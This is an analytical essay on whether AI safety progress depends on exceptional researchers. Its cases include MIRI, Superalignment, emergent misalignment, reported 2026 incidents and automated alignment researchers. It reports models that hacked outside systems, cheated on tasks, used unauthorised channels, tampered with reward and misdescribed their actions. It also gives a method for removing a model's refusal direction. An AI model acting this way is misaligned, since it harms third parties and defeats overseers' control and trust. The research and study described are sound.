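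### MIRI's private research and its change of course

In 2017, MIRI began a second programme that relied more on engineering. Its staff looked for new foundations for AI to replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They wanted a method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start, even if it ran more slowly. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and kept the technical details private.

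Soares believed this programme could use a wider range of people, because excellent engineers could turn the founders' ideas into software and test them. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. When it published *2018 in Review* (2019), it had hired three, including the well-known Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, and thought it would most likely have hired six to eight in total by the end of 2019.

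In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon. In December 2020, he reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Two of the people best placed to judge the programme had therefore been badly wrong about its prospects. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that alignment researchers struggle to recognise progress, and shows that his own group has the same difficulty.

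The failure is harder to interpret as evidence about talent. MIRI may have hired the wrong people or too few of them, chosen a bad approach, or attempted something that nobody could have done in three years. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they never saw the work. The second programme also resembled the supervised work that Shah recommends, and it failed even though MIRI's recruits were unusually able.

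MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and debating with other researchers. Bourgon then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader asked participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

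By the end of 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend the most advanced AI research. A member of its communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before, and had set up a team to study how governments could control the technology.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to Bourgon's update that research was still MIRI's greatest advantage and that the institute should do more experimental work to help regulators set safety standards. A reader feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

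Bourgon also reported that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. If they are right, recruiting the best living researchers will not be enough. But the failure of their own programmes is weak evidence for this, since at most a few dozen people worked on them.

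### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, for use over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had led the company's earlier alignment work. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of the earlier alignment team joined them.

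OpenAI also tried to recruit successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, which it called "fundamentally a machine learning problem". The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. The company said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

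In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed OpenAI's commitment but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. He wrote before the team had published anything, so his doubts were about the approach rather than the researchers.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's first paper addressed the problem of how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. Nobody had such a system to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. For each task they did three things:

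1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach.

If the student only copied its supervisor, it would score no better than the supervisor. The researchers hoped it would do better, because a large model already knows a lot about the task and may need the labels only to learn which question to answer. They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the student closed:

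gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best score − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right and the large model could get 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered half of the gap.

A student trained on faulty labels may learn its supervisor's mistakes. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student during training for confidence in its own answers. Suppose the supervisor labels a sentence "negative", but the student predicts "positive". Ordinary training would push the student's probability of "positive" towards 0. If the new method gave the student's answer three times as much weight as the label, the penalty would be lowest at a probability of 75%, so the student would still answer "positive".

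| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of gradually larger models helped, especially for the largest students |
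| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the same kind of text helped, but most of the gap remained |

The method worked worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to real alignment work, since companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. The researchers concluded that human feedback alone would probably be inadequate for superhuman models. They also gave two reasons the experiment may have been too easy. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so a future model may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The training data for the models they tested also included examples of people performing at the level the experiment required, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may not come from such examples and may be harder to draw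 out.

The experiment is good evidence that a well-equipped team can turn a vague worry into something measurable in a few months, but weaker evidence that only such a team could. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that outsiders could not have trained this way, but they noted that the method works with any pair of weak and strong models and gives quick feedback. They published code, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced $10 million in grants for students and other researchers. The team's unusual contribution was probably designing the experiment, which less experienced people could then repeat and improve.

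### The missing computing power

The team lasted less than a year. About six people familiar with it told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to the promised computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its leaders could ask for extra chips between the company's quarterly budgets, but executives routinely refused. One of *Fortune*'s sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

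OpenAI had never said how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 5% of the July 2023 total in each of the four years, or very little until the last year. One person told Kahn that the team never learned which. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

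The two percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023, while the later figure seems to be a share of what it had while the team was working. But two news organisations heard much the same account from several people, and the reports give no figures from OpenAI that contradict it.

In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then worsened, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

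Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25 people.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike but argued that safety and capabilities work should proceed together, with rigorous tests of the models then in development and less weight on theories about future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company had moved the researchers into its wider research division. That arrangement is close to LeCun's view that the people who design a system should make it safe. It could have given safety researchers more influence over products, but Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety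 would get enough priority.

Superalignment shows that distinguished leaders and expert staff can't do ambitious experiments if their company withholds the chips. It leaves open what they would have achieved with the full 20%. The team had used less than a quarter of its four years, so its failure to solve the problem is almost no evidence about whether machine-learning experts could solve it.

### Small teams and fellowship projects

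A much smaller group made one of the most influential recent discoveries in safety research. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a hidden security flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI's attitude to people. When the researchers then asked the model unrelated open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised tyrants, recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave humanity.

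On eight questions that the researchers selected, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the selected questions exaggerate how often the effect occurs. The team also trained models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned, so training on code alone was not the cause. In another test, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. Those models did not become misaligned either, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as the code itself.

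Unlike a model whose safeguards have broken down, a model with this behaviour may still refuse a direct request for harmful help while giving worse answers to open questions, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. A developer who tested only refusals could miss the change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Using a model's activations from before the narrow training, they could partly predict how it would answer a given question afterwards.

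Eight people wrote the original paper, led by Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. They needed no special access, since OpenAI sold the service they used to retrain GPT-4o, and they repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. They found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. Many people could have run the experiment, but the team had to notice that a few strange answers were important and then choose the comparisons that explained them. Evans had worked on AI safety for about a decade, so this is more an example of what a small team can do than of what an inexperienced one can.

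Less experienced researchers soon improved the experiment. MATS fellows Edward Turner and Anna Soligo worked with Neel Nanda and others on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The new models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

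They also showed how small a change could produce it. A layer of a neural network stores its weights in a grid, *W*. The fellows left the original weights alone and added the product of one column of numbers, *b*, and one row, *a*:

*W*′ = *W* + *ba*

A grid with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights, but a change to it can be built from one column and one row, which contain only 10,000 numbers in total. Making such a change in one place was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Other researchers can now study the effect more easily, because they know where the change is and can run the smaller models on modest hardware.

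Another MATS project explained how chat models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a steering vector from harmful and harmless requests and scaled it to a length of 1. They then removed the vector's direction, *r*, from the activations *h* as the model ran:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

For example, if *h* were (3, 4) and *r* were (1, 0), *h*′ would be (0, 4). Removing the direction in this way largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result held in 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights.

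Researchers have used the method widely, and so have people who want to remove the safeguards from open models. Whether it made AI safer depends on how much developers learned from seeing how fragile their safeguards were. The research was good science, and newcomers did much of the work in a few months.

Nanda mentored both fellowship projects, so they fit Shah's claim that people without long research careers can do useful work under good supervision. The projects don't show that the fellows would have succeeded alone, and the fellows may not have been ordinary, since MATS rejects most applicants.

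### Chris Olah and the start of a field

Chris Olah had little formal training when he began the work that led to mechanistic interpretability. He left university without a degree and accepted a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside university. He became known for a blog that explained neural networks with unusual clarity, then joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In 2015, he and two colleagues published images made by changing a picture until it strongly activated chosen parts of a neural network. The images showed what those parts responded to.

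Olah later led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his colleagues argued that researchers could find meaningful parts inside an image classifier and trace the connections between them. One of their examples was a unit that responds to cars. Units in the previous layer respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the connections make the car unit respond most when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom. The researchers could read this small part of the network's computation from its weights. Olah then helped found Anthropic, where he continued this research on language models.

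His career shows that degrees don't always reflect exceptional ability, but not that the work needed only ordinary ability. He also had support from Google and OpenAI, which gave him colleagues, computing power and years to pursue an unfashionable subject. His success depended on employers who judged him by his writing and early results instead of his qualifications.

Like Olah, Yudkowsky has no degree and started a research programme that attracted many followers. Olah could test his ideas on real networks from the beginning, which may explain much of the difference in their results. But interpretability has not yet achieved its original aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks.

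### What the comparison can support

| Case | People | Access and computing power | Main results | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from 2013 | A few unusual mathematicians | Little needed | Theorems about idealised agents | Continued on a smaller scale |
| MIRI, 2017 to 2020 | The founders, mathematicians and excellent engineers | Its own software | Mostly unpublished | Leaders judged that it had largely failed |
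| Superalignment, 2023 to 2024 | Chief scientist and machine-learning experts | OpenAI's models, but reportedly far less computing power than promised | Weak-to-strong generalisation | OpenAI closed the team |
| Betley and colleagues | Eight people with an experienced leader | A paid public service and open models | Emergent misalignment | Many follow-up studies |
| Two MATS projects | Newcomers with expert mentors | Open models | A simpler way to study emergent misalignment, and the refusal direction | Other researchers adopted the methods |
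| Olah | A researcher without a degree, later with teams | Large companies' models and computing power | Founding work in mechanistic interpretability | A large field, still short of its first aim |

The small teams look most successful in this table partly because people remember the projects that worked. If fellows complete 500 projects in a year and each has a 1% chance of becoming famous, about five will, even though a typical project attracts little notice. There was only one Superalignment team, so its outcome is well known. A fair comparison would also count the failed fellowship projects and divide the results by the time people spent on them. If Superalignment had 25 staff for its ten months, it used about 21 person-years, while two thousand fellows working for three months each would use 500.

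There was no control group either. Superalignment had more talent than a typical fellowship, but it also had a harder problem and faced hostile internal competition for chips. MIRI had gifted people but no reliable way to test their ideas. A funder could separate these causes by giving the same problem, tools and deadline to many teams that differed only in experience. The audit of a model with a hidden objective came close, but it had too few teams, and their access was unequal.

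People also disagree about which results count as successes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI saw most of the field as working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties. By that standard, the findings on emergent misalignment and the refusal direction would count for little, and MIRI's own theorems would also fall far short. A developer who wants to know how narrow training could spoil next month's model would rank the same results very differently.

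The bias towards remembered successes matters less for claims about what is possible. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every important safety result needs a famous scientist, a frontier developer's private data or a doctorate, and the cases include counterexamples for all three. They don't show how likely a newcomer is to succeed. They also don't include a counterexample to Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because no team has shown how to align a system much more capable than its overseers.

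## How individual researchers' work adds up to a safe system

The fellows who found the refusal direction had to be right only once, because anyone could then use their result. But a company that tests a dangerous model depends on many people being right every day, including those who design the tests, set up the computers and answer alarms at night, and one exceptional person cannot do all of their checking.

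### Best shot, sum and weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which people's contributions can combine into something they all share. Economists had traditionally assumed that the contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that the total may instead equal the largest contribution, which he called the best-shot rule, or the smallest, which he called the weakest-link rule. If *n* people contribute amounts *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the total *X* is:

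- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)

If three members contribute 2, 5 and 9, the group gets 16 under the sum rule, 9 under the best-shot rule and 2 under the weakest-link rule. Raising the strongest member's contribution from 9 to 10 adds nothing under the weakest-link rule, and neither does raising the weakest member's from 2 to 3 under the best-shot rule.

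The search for a theory of alignment follows the best-shot rule. If one person finds a way to tell whether a system smarter than its overseers shares their aims, everyone else's failed attempts no longer matter, as long as other researchers can recognise the right answer. A large testing programme is closer to a sum, because each tester adds some faults to the list. The security of a deployed system mostly follows the weakest-link rule, because an attacker or a misbehaving model needs only one opening.

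The rule also affects how hard people try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that people should rely on others' efforts most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this prediction. Someone who expects a colleague to contribute 9 adds nothing by contributing 5 under the best-shot rule, but under the weakest-link rule, whoever contributes least holds back the whole group. Work on a missing theory may therefore attract too few people, because each expects somebody cleverer to find it. Weak safeguards should be less neglected, but only if people know which one is weakest.

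### The arithmetic of talent

If a hundred researchers each have a 0.1% chance of making a breakthrough, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a hundred researchers together have about a 10% chance of success, one exceptional researcher with a 10% chance does about as well alone. At equal salaries, the hundred cost a hundred times as much, so a funder who can identify the exceptional researcher should hire that person first.

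The result depends heavily on the assumption that an ordinary researcher has a 0.1% chance. If the chance is one in a million, a hundred ordinary researchers together have only a 0.01% chance, and it would take about 105,000 to match the exceptional one. That is more than Aschenbrenner's guess at the number of researchers in all of machine learning. Nobody has measured an ordinary researcher's chance, but Yudkowsky's argument implies that it is close to zero for the hardest problems, while people who expect alignment to progress like other sciences would put it much higher.

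Talent matters less in a programme of tests. If a system has 1,000 faults and each tester finds a random 5% of them, one tester finds 50 and ten find about 401 different ones, since some of their discoveries overlap. A tester who is twice as good finds 100, barely more than the 97 or 98 that two ordinary testers find together, so an employer who cannot hire her can hire two ordinary testers instead. Hiring more ordinary testers does not help with faults they would never think of looking for, and a search for those is closer to a best-shot problem.

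For safeguards that must all hold, the probabilities multiply. Ten safeguards that are each 99% reliable hold together 90.4% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

| Change to the ten safeguards | All ten hold |
|---|---|
| None | 90.4% |
| One improves to 99.9% | 91.3% |
| One becomes perfect | 91.4% |
| One falls to 80% | 73.1% |
| All ten improve to 99.9% | 99.0% |

A brilliant engineer who works on only one safeguard can therefore add at most one percentage point, while a careless colleague can subtract seventeen. The company would gain more by raising the standard of all ten teams, or by asking the engineer to look for the safeguard that has fallen to 80%.

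### When the chances are not independent

These calculations assume independence, meaning that one person's success or one safeguard's failure doesn't change the odds for the others. Researchers who share teachers, funders and assumptions may not be independent. Suppose all hundred researchers follow the same approach, which has a 5% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each has a 2% chance of a breakthrough, and if it isn't, none of them can succeed. Each researcher's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the group's chance falls from 9.5% to 4.3%. Adding more researchers who follow the same approach could never raise it above 5%, but adding a few with a different approach could.

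Whether shared failures make a system more or less safe depends on how its safeguards are combined. If ten safeguards must all hold, and each holds 99% of the time, the system is safe 90.4% of the time when they fail independently and 99% of the time when they always fail together. But many safeguards are backups, and harm follows only if all of them fail. Three independent monitors that each catch 90% of dangerous actions would together miss one in a thousand. If all three miss the same actions, they miss one in ten, no better than a single monitor.

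A company has to close every route to serious harm from its system, and it may put several backups on each route. It helps if the people who build the backups have different training and make different mistakes.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Evidence from other sciences shows how scientists' work changes when a leading researcher dies, though it can't show how often a safety breakthrough will depend on one person. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. Comparing famous scientists' colleagues with everyone else would be misleading, because famous scientists attract good colleagues. The stars' deaths, however, had little to do with their collaborators' own prospects, so a later change in the collaborators' work probably came from losing the star.

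The collaborators' rate of publication, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average, and the decline lasted. The loss per person is modest, but across fifty collaborators it would add up to the output of two and a half to four people, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at whole fields after eminent life scientists died early. Articles by the scientists' collaborators fell by about 40%, according to PBS, while articles by everyone else rose by an average of 8%. The increase made up for the loss within five years. An 8% rise can offset a 40% fall if outsiders were already publishing far more papers. For example, if collaborators had published 100 a year and outsiders 500, each change would be 40 papers.

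The outsiders, many of whom had not worked in the star's field before, drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had edited journals, so most could not have kept newcomers out by rejecting their papers. Some researchers may just have been unwilling to challenge a famous person on that person's own subject.

Together, the studies suggest that an exceptional scientist makes close colleagues more productive but may discourage people with other ideas. This discouragement would matter most in a search for a missing theory, where one successful outsider is enough. However, the life sciences have many trained people ready to enter a field when a leader dies. A small field such as agent foundations might not, and losing its best theorist could end a line of work. Both studies also count papers and citations, which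 are poor measures of whether a field has solved its most important problem.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of cybersecurity skills. Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The companies' accounts show how failures in several people's work combined.

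Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with an outside partner, which had left internet access open. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so the models at first took real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents more to alignment problems than the first report had.

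In OpenAI's incident, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to weak isolation, gaps in monitoring, slow reactions to early warnings and the models' own behaviour.

| What failed | Anthropic's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Internet access was open when it should have been closed | Faulty set-ups made some training tasks impossible to do as intended |
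| Isolation | The company relied largely on a single layer of defence | The test environment depended on software with unknown flaws |
| Oversight | Staff generally checked only a sample of test records, after the event | Existing monitors did not run on these tests |
| Response to warnings | Reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about training tasks | Staff saw early signs, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know what they meant |
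| The models' behaviour | Explaining away evidence that systems were real, and causing harm in pursuit of a narrow task | Cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Three companies with different staff therefore had similar problems within a few months, which points more to industry-wide practices than to the ability of any one team.

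### Whether better researchers would have prevented them

Most of the failures in configuration and oversight could have been fixed without a scientific discovery. Somebody at Anthropic or its partner could have checked the internet connection before the tests began. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had put a great deal of skilled labour into some parts of its defences and too little into another, and under the weakest-link rule, strength in some parts cannot make up for weakness in another.

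Checking more test runs would also have helped more than having a more skilled reviewer. Anthropic's incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it later reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time, no matter how skilled the reviewer was.

OpenAI already had suitable monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because it is for OpenAI's August system, and the investigators had used hindsight to make their monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Still, it supports the Singapore contributors' judgement that developers could have prevented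 many incidents with methods they already had.

The incident also shows why safeguards should be independent. By deciding to treat these tests differently from its products, OpenAI removed several backups at once. It later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions, 0.1% get past all three. If all three are switched off for one in twenty of those actions, the share that gets through rises to about 5.1%. In its technical report, OpenAI now calls for several overlapping but independent controls for each security objective.

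Better research could have made more difference to the models' behaviour. No developer has a reliable way to stop models from cheating on difficult tasks. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed through their unauthorised channel. Removing impossible tasks is routine maintenance once someone has discovered that such tasks push models towards dangerous shortcuts. Training a model to stop safely when it meets an impossible task is still a research problem.

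To study the causes of this behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its test environment and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company concluded that heavy cheating during training can lead a model to take long series of harmful actions, and that its efforts to repair training environments had probably prevented worse incidents.

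Those repairs mostly required a lot of work. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, and its staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Researchers had to work out that these defects were dangerous, but finding and fixing them took many careful people. The experiment probably makes ordinary training look more dangerous than it is, because all 80 of its environments were faulty.

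OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This suggests that researchers can correct a specific fault within weeks once they know about it. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen, and correcting that failure did not make the model safer in every similar situation. The UK's AI Security Institute, using different simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

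### The authority to act

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance. More perceptive researchers might have argued harder for a halt, but several people had already noticed something wrong, and the company had no clear way to turn what they saw into a decision.

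The rules for stopping a project determine whose ability matters. Suppose five reviewers each independently have a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of them can stop the work, they will stop it 99% of the time. If all five have to agree, they will stop it only 7.8% of the time, and the least perceptive reviewer can block the decision to stop. But letting any reviewer stop work also means more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe projects, the five together will interrupt nearly 23% of them. A company under commercial pressure may then ignore alarms or take away the reviewers' power to stop work.

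After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An early test came on 20 September. According to Mint, monitors raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was far quicker than the response in May and June, but much slower than the 30-minute rule requires, if the rule applied to this alert. OpenAI then paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

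Anthropic had also let safety findings interrupt its work. In February, after seeing signs of cheating, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier version of the model. Noticing the problem took skill, but doing so protected users only because someone was willing to give up the expensive computing.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

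Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. It had, however, become less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to continue without permission, so the company had to decide how much risk of unauthorized action to accept for a more persistent model.

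In this case, safety findings clearly changed what a company did. The testers had to detect the deceptive behaviour, compare it with an earlier model's and convince people with the power to cancel a launch. They did not need to explain why the model was deceptive or know how to fix it. By contrast, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team could not obtain the computing power their company had promised them.

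The quality of the research was probably not the only reason for the decision, and the same test results might have carried less weight a year earlier. OpenAI had recently had two serious incidents, and Altman had publicly called for slower development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the company also faced a Senate hearing and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general sought to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

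Cancelling a release also leaves other risks in place. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test before release would have come too late. OpenAI still planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further for later versions.

On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The delay gave researchers time to work on the faults they had found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the launch is weak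 evidence that they fixed them, because OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the new model met it.

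## Whether automated research makes human ability matter less

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and refines alignment experiments. If such agents work well, a safety team can get more research done by paying for more computing, and depends less on hiring gifted people. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents can already do this research on problems where results can be scored reliably. Agents running on the same model did badly on questions where somebody first has to decide what would count as an answer.

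### Agents on a problem with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's faulty labels. They used the same measure as that team, the share of the performance gap recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

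The agents' methods did not always work on other data and models. The best one also succeeded on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method in too limited a way, but they say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

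The agents made faster progress when each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Without one, most soon converged on a few approaches. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described proposing these directions as the only meaningful human part in the research. But people also chose the problem, built the datasets and removed patterns that would have let an agent score well without solving it. The agents still found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. The team concluded that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

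### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten faults to correct: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault they chose a small open model that showed it, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked for up to 48 hours:

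1. Four other agents surveyed the published methods and wrote each one up as a recipe.
2. Each of the five agents read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then wrote a short paper describing its next method before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. An agent could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions.
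4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the whole team, and the agent began again.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 closes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 of the gap. The program then combined the fractions by their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An invented example shows how this differs from an ordinary average:

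| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

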